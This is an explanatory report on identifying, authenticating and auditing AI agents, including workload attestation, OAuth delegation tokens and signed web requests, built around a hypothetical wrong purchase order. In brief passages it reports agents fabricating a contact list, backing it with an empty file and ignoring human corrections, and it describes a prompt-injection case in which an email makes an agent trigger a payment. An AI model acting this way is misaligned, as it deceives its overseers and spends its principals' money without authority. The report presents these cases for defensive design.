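# Agent identity, lifecycle visibility and audit logging for AI agents

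## AI agents and the problem of tracing what they did

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. The tools are outside programs and services, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment service. A system that sends an order itself is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the order for someone else to send is not. The line is not sharp, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when people specify less of its behaviour in advance, when it acts more directly on the world, and when it works towards goals over longer periods. An image classifier has very little agency, while a system that plans and books a holiday has much more. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) regards OpenAI's release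 of Operator in January 2025 as a watershed. Operator was an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries and book flights.

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software that turns this text into action by giving the model instructions, memory and tools and running its steps. The model proposes a step, such as a search for suppliers. The scaffold runs the search and returns the results to the model, which proposes the next step, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the part that runs this loop the harness and reserves "scaffold" for the added tools and memory. Chan and colleagues call all of it scaffolding, and the distinction rarely matters for tracing.

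An agent usually involves several parties. Developers build the model or the rest of the agent, and one agent can easily have two or three of them. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for its use. Microsoft, for instance, deploys OpenAI's models in its own products. A tool provider operates an outside service that the agent calls, such as a flight-booking site. A deployer can in principle see all of its agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service.

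An agent can also start or call another agent, known as a sub-agent, to do part of a task. Chan and colleagues worried about sub-agents because each one is another place where something can break or an attacker can get in, and because stopping the first agent may not stop the ones it started. They added that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

### A wrong order

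In a hypothetical case, Ana, who works in purchasing at a manufacturing company, asks the company's purchasing agent to find a supplier for 40 replacement pumps and place the order. The agent starts a supplier-search sub-agent, which returns a name. The agent then calls an outside payment service, and an order worth 48,000 euros goes to a supplier the company never meant to buy from. The company is the deployer. A software vendor wrote the scaffold around a model from an AI company, so both are developers, and the payment service is a tool provider. Ana's chat window shows her request and a message that the order has gone through.

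An ordinary chatbot only produces text, so that transcript would record most of what it did. Here the last message followed a series of steps that Ana never saw. To address this problem, the auditing software in *A²E* (2026) records steps at the points where the agent's own software carries them out, so nobody has to rely on the agent's description of what it did. The test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) also keeps the full text that the scaffold assembled for the model before each step, so a researcher can read what the model was given instead of guessing from the output. This could matter a lot for Ana's order, because a wrong name in the search results and a wrong choice from correct results would produce the same cheerful message.

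An agent's mistakes are harder to trace when it works with other agents. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies share a chat and a file system. Four of them were organising an event when one, running OpenAI's o3, falsely claimed there was a list of 93 contacts. It asked another, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Someone reading only the conversation of an agent that joined the search late would not find the source of the error, because it reached that agent through a file rather than a message.

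An agent's actions can also be hard to trace across organisations. The payment service keeps its own records on its own machines, and Reid and colleagues point out that two sets of records may be impossible to join unless the organisations have arranged for it beforehand. The service may not even be able to tell that its customer was an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found only seven whose developers publish stable technical details by which a website can recognise them. Six are explicitly documented as looking like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests so that the receiving site can check where they came from. The index did not test the agents, so some of the others may be easier to recognise in practice than their documentation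 suggests.

### Visibility

Chan and colleagues call the missing information "visibility", meaning information about where, why and how people use AI agents, and about who uses them. It differs from explainability, which concerns why a model produced a particular output. An investigator could reconstruct every step of Ana's order without learning why the model preferred one supplier's name to another.

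Their argument for visibility is based on how people have long overseen work they delegate to others. Employers review their staff, and shareholders have auditors check what managers did. Delegating the same work to agents does not automatically bring such oversight. Testing an agent before release cannot replace it, because users later connect the agent to new tools and give it new instructions, so two copies of the same system can behave quite differently.

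They proposed three kinds of measure:

- An agent identifier is a label by which others can tell that an agent is involved and, if the label is specific enough, which one.
- Real-time monitoring is analysis of an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone or something can intervene.
- Activity logs are records of certain of an agent's inputs and outputs, from which investigators can later work out what happened and who was responsible.

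An audit log is a stricter version of the last of these because it is protected and kept for others to check. Chan and colleagues wanted more research before anyone put the measures in place, partly because of privacy. If agents take over much of what a person does, recording the agents could reveal nearly as much as recording the person directly.

When they wrote, agents still failed at some simple tasks, and much of the case for visibility was about future agents. Agents have since come into wide use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents at organisations with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Most of these agents still do fairly limited work. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian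 industry in mid-2026, found that organisations seldom connect agents to one another on purpose, though coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Ana's company, which uses a sub-agent and automatic payments, is therefore somewhat ahead of common practice, though every part of its system already exists.

### Identity, permission and proof

Much of the work on tracing agents borrows from computer security, where a few everyday words have narrow meanings. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask separate questions about identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing, which are best kept distinct.

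Identification relies on names, or identifiers. In NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity, an identifier belongs to only one entity within a given context. Any program can claim to be the purchasing agent of Ana's company, and authentication checks that claim. One NIST definition describes authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", which includes software. Authorisation is the decision whether this user or program may do what it is asking to do. The payment service might authenticate the purchasing agent and still refuse to let it spend 48,000 euros. All of these checks can succeed even when the order goes to the wrong firm, because none of them assesses whether the order was a good idea.

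To pass such checks, an agent presents a credential, which is data, such as a key, a certificate or a token, that proves its identity or its rights. An access token is a string of characters. *Access tokens*, a chapter of an online guide to the OAuth authorisation standard, describes it as representing an application's authorisation to reach certain parts of a user's data. The application attaches the string to its request without needing to understand it, and the service that receives the request works out what the string permits. Anyone who holds a bearer token, the common kind, can use it, as Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out in NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about agents and identity. If the payment service received a valid bearer token with Ana's order, that shows that someone had granted a permission, but not that the purchasing agent was the one using it.

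A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from data of any length. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to data that produces it, or find two different pieces of data with the same hash. If someone changes the amount on the order from 48,000 to 4,800 euros, the hash changes too, so anyone who kept the old hash can tell that the record has changed, though not who changed it.

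A digital signature shows who signed a piece of data. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to create the signature, and others use the public key to verify that it came from the holder of the private key and that the data has not changed since. Signing does not encrypt the data or make it true. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation that signs a record of its agent's actions commits itself to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the actions took place.

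### What the investigators want to know

After Ana reports the mistake, the company's investigators want to know which agent placed the order, which version was running, on whose authority it acted, and what happened step by step.

It can be hard to tell which agent placed the order. The company may have several copies of the purchasing agent running at once (each running copy is an instance), and these copies and the sub-agents they start might all use one account at the payment service. Reid and colleagues list shared accounts among the ways an organisation loses the link between an action and the person responsible for it. Fisher and Galluzzo describe people's habit of sharing their own passwords with agents, which may be even more awkward for Ana. If she did that, the payment service's records would show that she placed the order.

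An agent's version is hard to establish because its parts can change independently. The vendor may have updated the scaffold, or someone at the company may have edited the instructions. Even the model is uncertain, since the model name a customer requests may not always refer to the same model. For that reason, the test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports back.

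Ordinary technical records contain the least information about who authorised an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Tool use was clearly present in 40 of them, and monitoring or traces (linked records of all the steps in one run) in 37. Yet the paper argues that knowing an agent called a service does not show who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result. Ana asked for pumps, but that may not have amounted to permission to spend 48,000 euros with a firm she had never heard of. Permissions can also change while an agent is working. Reid and colleagues imagine a procurement agent with a limit of 20,000 dollars, which its owner cuts to 10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above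 the new limit.

The sub-agent may have returned the wrong name, the purchasing agent may have confused two correct names, or a web page may have contained text that steered the search. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. An attacker may also be responsible. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on 2026 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes compromised agents that approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

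## What makes an agent identifiable

To find out which agent placed Ana's order, the company's investigators must first decide what counts as one agent. The purchasing agent combines a model, a scaffold, instructions, tools and memory, and several copies of it may run at once. Each component and each copy can have its own identifier.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a submission by a standards body for online identity, distinguishes five identities in an agent system: the software, the running instance, the context that shapes its behaviour, the holder of the credential, and the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The group that wrote it warns that security assessments often run these together and miss weaknesses as a result. Investigators need an even finer division, because different people can change the model, the instructions and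 the tools at different times. For the purchasing agent it could look like this:

| Layer | In the purchasing agent | When the identifier should change |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agent | The name under which the company lists it | Never during its working life |
| Model | The version supplied by the AI company | When the AI company or the vendor changes the model |
| Scaffold | The vendor's software | With each release |
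| Instructions | The text on how to choose a supplier | With every edit |
| Tools | Supplier search, payment service | When someone adds, removes or alters a tool |
| Memory | Notes from earlier orders | With every saved change |
| Instance | One running copy | Each time a copy starts |
| Run | Ana's request for 40 pumps | With each new task |

Suppose someone in the purchasing department edited the instructions on the morning of Ana's order to make the agent favour suppliers who can deliver within a week. Two copies had started the day before and still used the old text, while a third used the new one. All three are called "purchasing agent", so a record with only that name would not show whether the edit contributed to the wrong order. A hash of the instructions would show which text the copy that placed the order had used, provided the company also kept the text.

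The other layers are harder to identify. The agent changes its memory while it works, so an identifier for the memory can only refer to a copy saved at a particular moment. If the model runs on the provider's machines, the company using the agent cannot compute a hash of the model and has to rely on the version name that the provider reports.

### When an agent changes

The OpenID Foundation group considers it unresolved whether an agent should keep its identity after an update. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a unique identity that lasts for the agent's whole life, along with a record of its code and model versions. It also recommends a separate identity for each running instance, so in practice a company needs at least two identifiers for each agent. This seems right for Ana's company. With a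 lasting identity, the company doesn't have to transfer the agent's owner, permissions and history every time someone edits its instructions. The records also need to show which version was running, so that people can connect a change in the agent's behaviour with the edit that caused it.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines what makes an agent the same over time as its stored identity, memory and executable code, and treats the model and harness as replaceable. The paper also describes a case in which someone copies the same memory into two processes, and it is unclear whether both are the original. This may not matter much to an investigator, as long as each copy has its own instance identifier from then on.

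An agent can keep the same name while its behaviour changes a lot. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to measure this change. A tester first runs the agent in two fresh sessions with the same model, stored state and task format, to see how much its behaviour varies when the set-up stays the same. The tester then replaces only the model, and a separate model scores the outputs without seeing the agent's internal state. The difference counts as "identity drift" only if it is larger than the variation between the first two sessions. A deployer could use this test to decide whether the purchasing agent should keep its permissions after a model update.

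*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully agents keep to a declared identity, explicitly separates this faithfulness from cryptographic identity. Its test would not help prove which copy of an agent placed an order, because two copies could behave identically and still be separate instances, with different credentials and responsibility for different orders.

### Identifiers and agent cards

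An identifier in the company's own files does not help the payment service. Chan and colleagues set out three decisions in designing an identifier that others can use: which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and how specific it is to one agent.

The form of the identifier depends on the output. An image can carry a watermark, although a hostile user may be able to remove it easily. A request to an outside service can carry a header, a short line of text sent with the request. Chan and colleagues think identification may matter most for significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for computing power above a certain amount. Ana's agent could therefore browse supplier catalogues without an identifier but attach one to the order.

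In a payment, the identifier could be visible to the bank, the other party and the operator of the payment service, or to only some of them. The supplier in Ana's case might have queried a first order for 40 pumps if it had known that software placed it. Other agents may also need to see identifiers, because some problems only appear when agents interact.

How specific an identifier should be depends on its use. For disclosure rules, it may be enough to show that some agent took part, but investigating an incident is much easier if the identifier points to a particular agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, which can be as narrow as one chat session. It compares them with the identifier of a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other aircraft of the same class. If Ana's company found a fault in one copy of the purchasing agent,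 it would want to know which other copies shared the faulty part.

Chan and colleagues call the information attached to an identifier an agent card. Their list of possible contents falls into three groups:

- **The underlying system:** how agentic and how general tests have found it to be, previous incidents, worrying results from safety tests, and dependencies, such as the model from which developers fine-tuned it.
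- **The specific instance:** whether a user or another agent created it, its goal, its tools and permissions, how long it may run, the sector it works in, how many people it can affect and how badly, and how easily people can oversee it.
- **The people and organisations involved:** the user, the developers, including whoever built the scaffold, and the compute provider, which supplies the hardware.

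The entry on who created an instance would matter for the supplier-search sub-agent, because its card would name the purchasing agent, not Ana, as its creator. The entry on goals covers both what the user asked for and what the system appears to be pursuing, so someone has to judge the system's apparent goals and revise that judgement. Chan and colleagues describe a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams, finds an identifier in the transactions, looks up the card and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

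A more detailed agent card takes more work to compile and reveals more about the user, so Chan and colleagues would ask for more detail when the activity is riskier. The Coalition for Secure AI uses "agent card" more narrowly, to mean the code, configuration and policy from which a company derives each instance's identity.

### Proving which software is running

Anyone can copy a name into a header or onto a card. For software inside an organisation, both NIST's staff and the OpenID Foundation's group recommend SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. It is a set of specifications for giving identities to workloads, which are running pieces of software. SPIRE is a program that puts the specifications into practice. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process in detail, and for the purchasing agent it would go roughly as follows:

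1. **Registration.** An administrator enters an identifier for the purchasing agent on the company's SPIRE server, together with the properties a program must have to receive it. These could include the user account it runs under and its location on the disk.
2. **Attestation of the machine.** The company installs a SPIRE helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.) When the helper first contacts the server, it has to prove which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it sends an identity document that Amazon issued to that machine, and the server asks Amazon whether the document is valid. Elsewhere the proof may be a key in a security chip or a token that expires after one use.
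3. **Preparation.** The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and a list of the identities that programs on that machine may receive. The helper generates keys, has the server sign a certificate for each identity and stores the certificates.
4. **Attestation of the software.** The purchasing agent starts and asks the helper for its identity, without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up its properties and compares them with those the administrator registered.
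5. **Issue.** If the properties match, the helper gives the purchasing agent the certificate, which links the agent's identifier to a public key, and the agent can use the matching private key.
6. **Renewal.** The certificate is valid only for a short time. A guide from the vendor Evertrust describes how the helper's local interface streams updated certificates to the program, so nobody has to replace them by hand.

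When the purchasing agent connects to the company's order database, the database checks the server's signature on the certificate and requires the agent to prove that it holds the private key. A thief who copied only the certificate would fail this check, and one who also stole the key could use it only until the certificate expired.

The check shows that the connecting software holds a key issued to a program with the registered properties, on a machine that had proved its own identity. According to CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, the verification covers the infrastructure and "how that workload was provisioned" onto it. Three copies of the purchasing agent under the same service account will match one entry and receive the same identifier unless the administrator registers them separately. The company would then know that its purchasing agent had placed the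 order, but not which copy.

The certificate also does not show that the instructions are unaltered. If the registered properties are a user account and a file location, someone can edit the instruction file and the agent will still receive its certificate. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a stronger check for high-risk agents, partly because an attacker could swap the approved model for another while the agent kept its credentials. In this check, someone signs a manifest listing the code's hash, its version and the signer's identity, and attestation confirms that the loaded software matches the manifest. A policy can require the same check for the model. Some processors go further and run the code in a protected area that generates the key itself, then produce evidence linking that key to a measurement of the code.

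Attestation covers only what was present when the measurement was taken. A supplier's web page could contain an instruction to choose a particular firm, and the agent would read it after every check had succeeded. Attestation also cannot show that the agent's original, unaltered instructions were any good.

### Borrowed passwords and static keys

Many deployers skip this work and give the agent an existing credential. In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo describe how this destroys accountability. If Ana had shared her password, nobody could prove afterwards whether she or the agent had placed the order. The system would lack what security specialists call non-repudiation, the assurance that someone who took an action cannot credibly deny it later. Fisher and Galluzzo stress its importance for financial transactions and health information.

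Members of the OpenID Foundation's group report that insurers run agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and that private equity firms let AI assistants read documents using partners' accounts. An agent using a person's login is also hard to stop. The company could not cut off the purchasing agent without also locking Ana out. If the agent had its own credential, the company could withdraw that and leave her account alone.

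A static API key is a fixed string that gives access to an outside service and, like a bearer token, works for anyone who has it. If the purchasing agent and an old reporting script share one key, the payment service will log the same key for both. Fisher and Galluzzo add that such keys usually give access to everything the service offers, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who stole the key could place an order that looks just like one from the agent.

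Tokens that expire are better only if they expire soon. The OpenID group found a production system whose tokens lasted four months, and recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent work. Fisher and Galluzzo also point to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a private key so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

Deployers sometimes have little choice but to use API keys. When the OpenID group wrote in March 2026, direct access to most model services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them. A company could keep the keys away from its agents by placing a gateway between the agents and the services, but it would then have another system to run. The group's members also reported that companies gave their identity teams days, not months, to connect an agent, and such short deadlines make reusing an existing key very tempting.

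Agents on an employee's computer often run under that employee's user account. They then have broad access to the employee's files and programs, and the computer records their commands as the employee's. SPIRE's check of the user account could not distinguish the agent from Ana's browser, since both would run as Ana. Fisher and Galluzzo note that local agents also make it hard to keep a central list of agents. They want every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. They also recommend confining a local agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with access only to what the agent needs.

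### Agents from outside the organisation

The payment service has to recognise an agent that somebody else runs, but it did not install SPIRE on the company's machines and has no reason to trust the company's server. Many websites still identify a program by its User-Agent string, a line of text the program sends as its name, but any program can send any name.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how websites respond to an agent's declared name. They fetched pages from the most popular websites in October 2026, both as an ordinary Chrome browser and with only the declared name changed, and obtained usable comparisons for 4,705 sites. When their program called itself ChatGPT-User, 74% of sites returned the same page, 5% returned an altered page and 21% refused the request. Only 5.7% refused it when it used the name of an invented research bot, so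 sites were reacting largely to names they recognised.

The researchers then used Anthropic's own page fetcher to request 180 pages that sites had refused to give their imitation of it. Both used the name Claude-User, but Anthropic's requests came from an internet address the company publishes as its own. Its fetcher received 77% of the pages and declined to fetch another 14%, and the sites blocked only 2%. It also ran on different software, so the address may not explain the whole gap. Even so, most of these sites apparently accepted Anthropic's agent and refused the imitation because its identity was unproven.

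This gives operators who cannot prove their names a reason to hide them. Chen and colleagues found that 61% of the refusals a program received under AI names disappeared when the same program claimed to be Chrome. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. They also report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself.

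Published IP addresses identify agents imperfectly, because operators often rent machines from a cloud provider and the address may belong to the provider. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose signatures instead. Under their draft standard, known as Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes its public keys at a fixed web address. The agent signs each request with a private key and includes that web address, and the receiving site fetches the keys and checks the signature. The site can then log, limit or block requests by web address. The operator can replace its keys and remain recognisable because the web address is the identifier.

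The draft requires the signature to cover the name of the receiving site and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours away, but not the body of the request. If the purchasing agent signed only the required parts, the signature would still be valid after someone changed the amount in the order, and anyone who had observed the request could reuse the signature at the same site until it expired. An agent that makes payments should therefore also sign a hash of the body, which the draft allows. If a vendor used one web address to identify all its customers' agents, the payment service could recognise the vendor but not Ana's company.

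The Coalition for Secure AI describes two ways a service can handle outside agents. It can register each agent in advance and give it keys, which offers strong guarantees but takes effort for every new agent. Or it can decide on each request by checking signed, short-lived credentials. For unknown agents, the Coalition recommends cautious defaults, such as read-only access. A payment service would probably want registration, because agents with read-only access can't make payments.

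Adoption of signed requests has grown since the end of 2025, when only one of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed used them. The vendor Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, as signing requests by default. It names Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, among those that check signatures. The security vendor CHEQ reports that Shopify announced support in May 2026 and that Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted the draft only in September 2026, and Lumar still calls the method niche on the open web. For now, a website can infer very little from a missing signature about whether its visitor is an agent.

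### Identity and trustworthiness

One reasonable objection is that none of this shows whether an agent deserves trust. Meunier and Major concede that a valid signature in their own scheme does not reveal who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, so the identity does not prove that a language model is involved.

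People need to be able to identify an agent, however it behaves, to hold anyone accountable for its actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that identifiers help people respond to incidents and act against the particular agent causing harm. It compares them to the process numbers that let an operating system monitor and restrict individual programs. Without identifiers, a payment service might have to block every agent to stop one. An agent also needs a stable identifier to build a record of good conduct, because sites have to recognise it when it returns.

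This reply is convincing inside Ana's company, which controls who can register an agent and can name a person responsible for each one. It is weaker on the open web, because Web Bot Auth does not prevent an operator from abandoning a web address after a fraud and setting up another. Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. An identifier helps against dishonest operators only if it leads to someone who would lose something by abandoning it, such as a company with a contract. The OpenID Foundation's group therefore wants common authorities that vouch for credential issuers, to replace the lists that many organisations now keep by hand.

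Attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users, which is a reason to use specific identifiers sparingly. *IDs for AI Systems* considers them most justified where an AI system could have a large effect on the world. It gives the example of financial transactions, which would include Ana's order.

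## Linking an agent's action to the person who authorised it

Suppose the purchasing agent has its own identifier and certificate, so the investigators know that it placed the order. They still need to find out whether it was acting for Ana and whether she had authorised it to spend 48,000 euros with this supplier. What they can find out depends largely on how the agent got access to the payment service.

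### Acting as Ana or acting for Ana

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates a user receives some of the user's rights, and services that receive its token can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and services can see that it is acting for the user.

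Impersonation is safer than sharing a password, because the token can cover a single service and expire within an hour. But it leaves the payment service with much the same record:

| How the agent gets access | What the payment service can log | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's password | Ana placed an order | Any sign of the agent |
| A token that impersonates Ana | Ana placed an order | Any sign of the agent, though the server that issued the token may have a record |
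| The agent's own rights | The purchasing agent placed an order | Any sign of Ana |
| Rights that Ana delegated | The purchasing agent placed an order for Ana | Whether Ana wanted this order |

An agent's own rights are appropriate for work that no particular person requested, such as a nightly stock check. The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to keep these rights separate from those the agent uses on people's behalf. It prefers delegation to impersonation for anything beyond simple tools.

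Companies often let agents impersonate users because of how OAuth originally worked. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth's assumptions about human users don't fit agents, so a company that applies the standard unchanged has to let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a broad API key. Token exchange is an alternative.

### Token exchange step by step

In OAuth, an authorisation server issues tokens and other services accept them. Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. For Ana's order it could work as follows:

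1. Ana logs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token for her. The token can include a field called `may_act`, which lists the purchasing agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The purchasing agent sends the server two tokens: a subject token that identifies Ana and an actor token that identifies the agent. It also states where it wants to use the new token and what permissions it needs.
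3. The server authenticates the agent, perhaps through its workload certificate, and validates both tokens. It can compare the agent with the `may_act` field and apply the company's own rules about who may act for whom.
4. The server issues a new token that identifies both Ana and the agent. The tokens in the standard's examples last between one minute and one hour.
5. The agent sends this token to the payment service along with the order.

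Several of these steps are optional, so a company could follow the standard and still have logs that show only Ana. If the agent sends only Ana's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if the agent sends its own token too, the server may issue a token that leaves the agent out. The company can also skip authenticating the agent, but then anyone who stole Ana's token could trade it for others.

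With delegation, a simplified version of the new token would look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "exp": 1796461500,
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent"
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The `scope` field contains the permission. The outer `sub` (subject) field identifies Ana, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent acting for her.

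Before it placed the order, the purchasing agent called the supplier-search sub-agent, which needed to read the company's supplier database. The sub-agent could trade the token it received from the purchasing agent for this one:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.company.example",
  "exp": 1796461200,
  "scope": "suppliers:read",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
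  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-search-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. If the server signed the token, the supplier database can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. It can also check that the token is meant for this database, has not expired and permits reading. It can then use Ana's identity and the sub-agent's to decide whether to allow the request.

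Jones and colleagues specify that the earlier actors recorded in a token are "informational only" and that services must ignore them when deciding on access. Investigators can use this record to reconstruct the chain, but a database that follows the standard cannot refuse a request because the purchasing agent handled it earlier. If the company wants to block requests that have passed through an agent it distrusts, it would have to do so at the authorisation server, before the server issues the token.

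The payment token doesn't mention the sub-agent that supplied the supplier's name, because the sub-agent only passed information to the purchasing agent and never had authority to pay. Because of cases like this, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, treats the path of authority and the path of information as separate things to record. If the sub-agent's search caused Ana's wrong order, even a complete record of delegation would not show it.

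### A delegation that Ana signs

In token exchange, the company's server attests to the delegation without Ana's signature. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that the user sign the delegation, so that an outside service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using.

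The scheme has three tokens. The user's ID token is the ordinary kind issued by a login service. An agent-ID token describes the agent, and can contain anything from a bare identifier to documentation of the agent's limitations. The user would then sign a delegation token containing references to the other two, such as their hashes, so that nobody could attach the user's permission to a different agent. The delegation token would also contain the limits of the permission and an expiry time, and could include an address where services record what the agent does.

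This could help if the company and the payment service disagreed about the order, because the payment service would have Ana's signature as well as the company's word. It would also be more work for the company, since every employee who used an agent would need a private key and a safe place to keep it.

### Chains of several agents

Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. The supplier-search sub-agent needs to read a database but not to place orders, so it should receive fewer rights than the purchasing agent. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends narrowing permissions at each step and says they must never exceed those of the person or system that delegated them. It also wants companies to limit how many times agents can pass a task on.

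Token exchange allows a company to narrow permissions but doesn't guarantee it. Surapani and colleagues also examined Amazon's Bedrock Agents service and found that one agent calls another under permissions attached to its role, not under a narrower set of the permissions the user delegated. Some other tokens, such as macaroons, do enforce narrowing. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction such as "read only" or "until 10:05", but can't remove an existing one. The service at the end of the chain still has to be able to interpret the restriction.

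An agent can also fail to pass on context when it delegates a task. The purchasing agent might tell its sub-agent to "find a pump supplier" without passing on Ana's name or her price limit. If the sub-agent then uses only its own certificate, the database receives a valid request that nobody can connect to a person. Surapani and colleagues consider such requests more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the vendor Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, but warn that industry surveys like this may be biased.

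The problem is worse between organisations. Suppose the supplier had its own sales agent, which called other agents to check stock and arrange delivery. Each company could verify the agent it dealt with directly, but might know nothing about the ones behind it. Surapani and colleagues assessed a workflow of this kind against seven requirements, including attribution, narrowing of rights and tamper-resistant records, and concluded that it met none of them, even partially. They found no documented implementation and built the example from protocol descriptions, so their result is better evidence about the available standards than about what companies do.

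The token format is part of the difficulty. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that OAuth token exchange allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain of actors. Their *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* proposes six sets of rules, some of which disclose the full chain and others only part of it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to represent the actor across several types of token. Both are individual drafts, so companies can't yet expect their partners to support them.

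A permission can also stop fitting the task while it is still valid, which Surapani and colleagues call authorisation decay. An action that made sense as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth, and a token can outlast the task it was for. If Ana cancelled her request at 10:00, the agent might still hold a token that worked until 10:30. Cancelling her original token might not help, because later changes to it don't automatically carry over to the token the agent received in exchange.

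Something an agent reads can change its task. In one of the review's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it makes the payment. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that someone else tricks into using them.

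The review mainly recommends using software outside the model to check every tool call against the delegated task. A model can misread its instructions or follow an attacker's, so its decision to act shouldn't count as permission. Several research systems already do this, but there is no standard method across agents. The review found even less progress on limiting what an agent can infer by combining sources it is allowed to read individually.

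### Adding detail and proof to tokens

The permission `orders:create` would let the purchasing agent order anything from anyone. Rich Authorization Requests, a published standard (RFC 9396), allows an application to request something much more specific. For the pumps, the extra field might look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "item": "replacement pump",
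  "quantity": 40,
  "max_total_eur": 30000,
  "suppliers": "company-approved-list"
}]
```

A payment service that enforced these limits would have refused Ana's order because of both the amount and the supplier. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a similar rule, under which an agent can pay an invoice only if it is working for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70.

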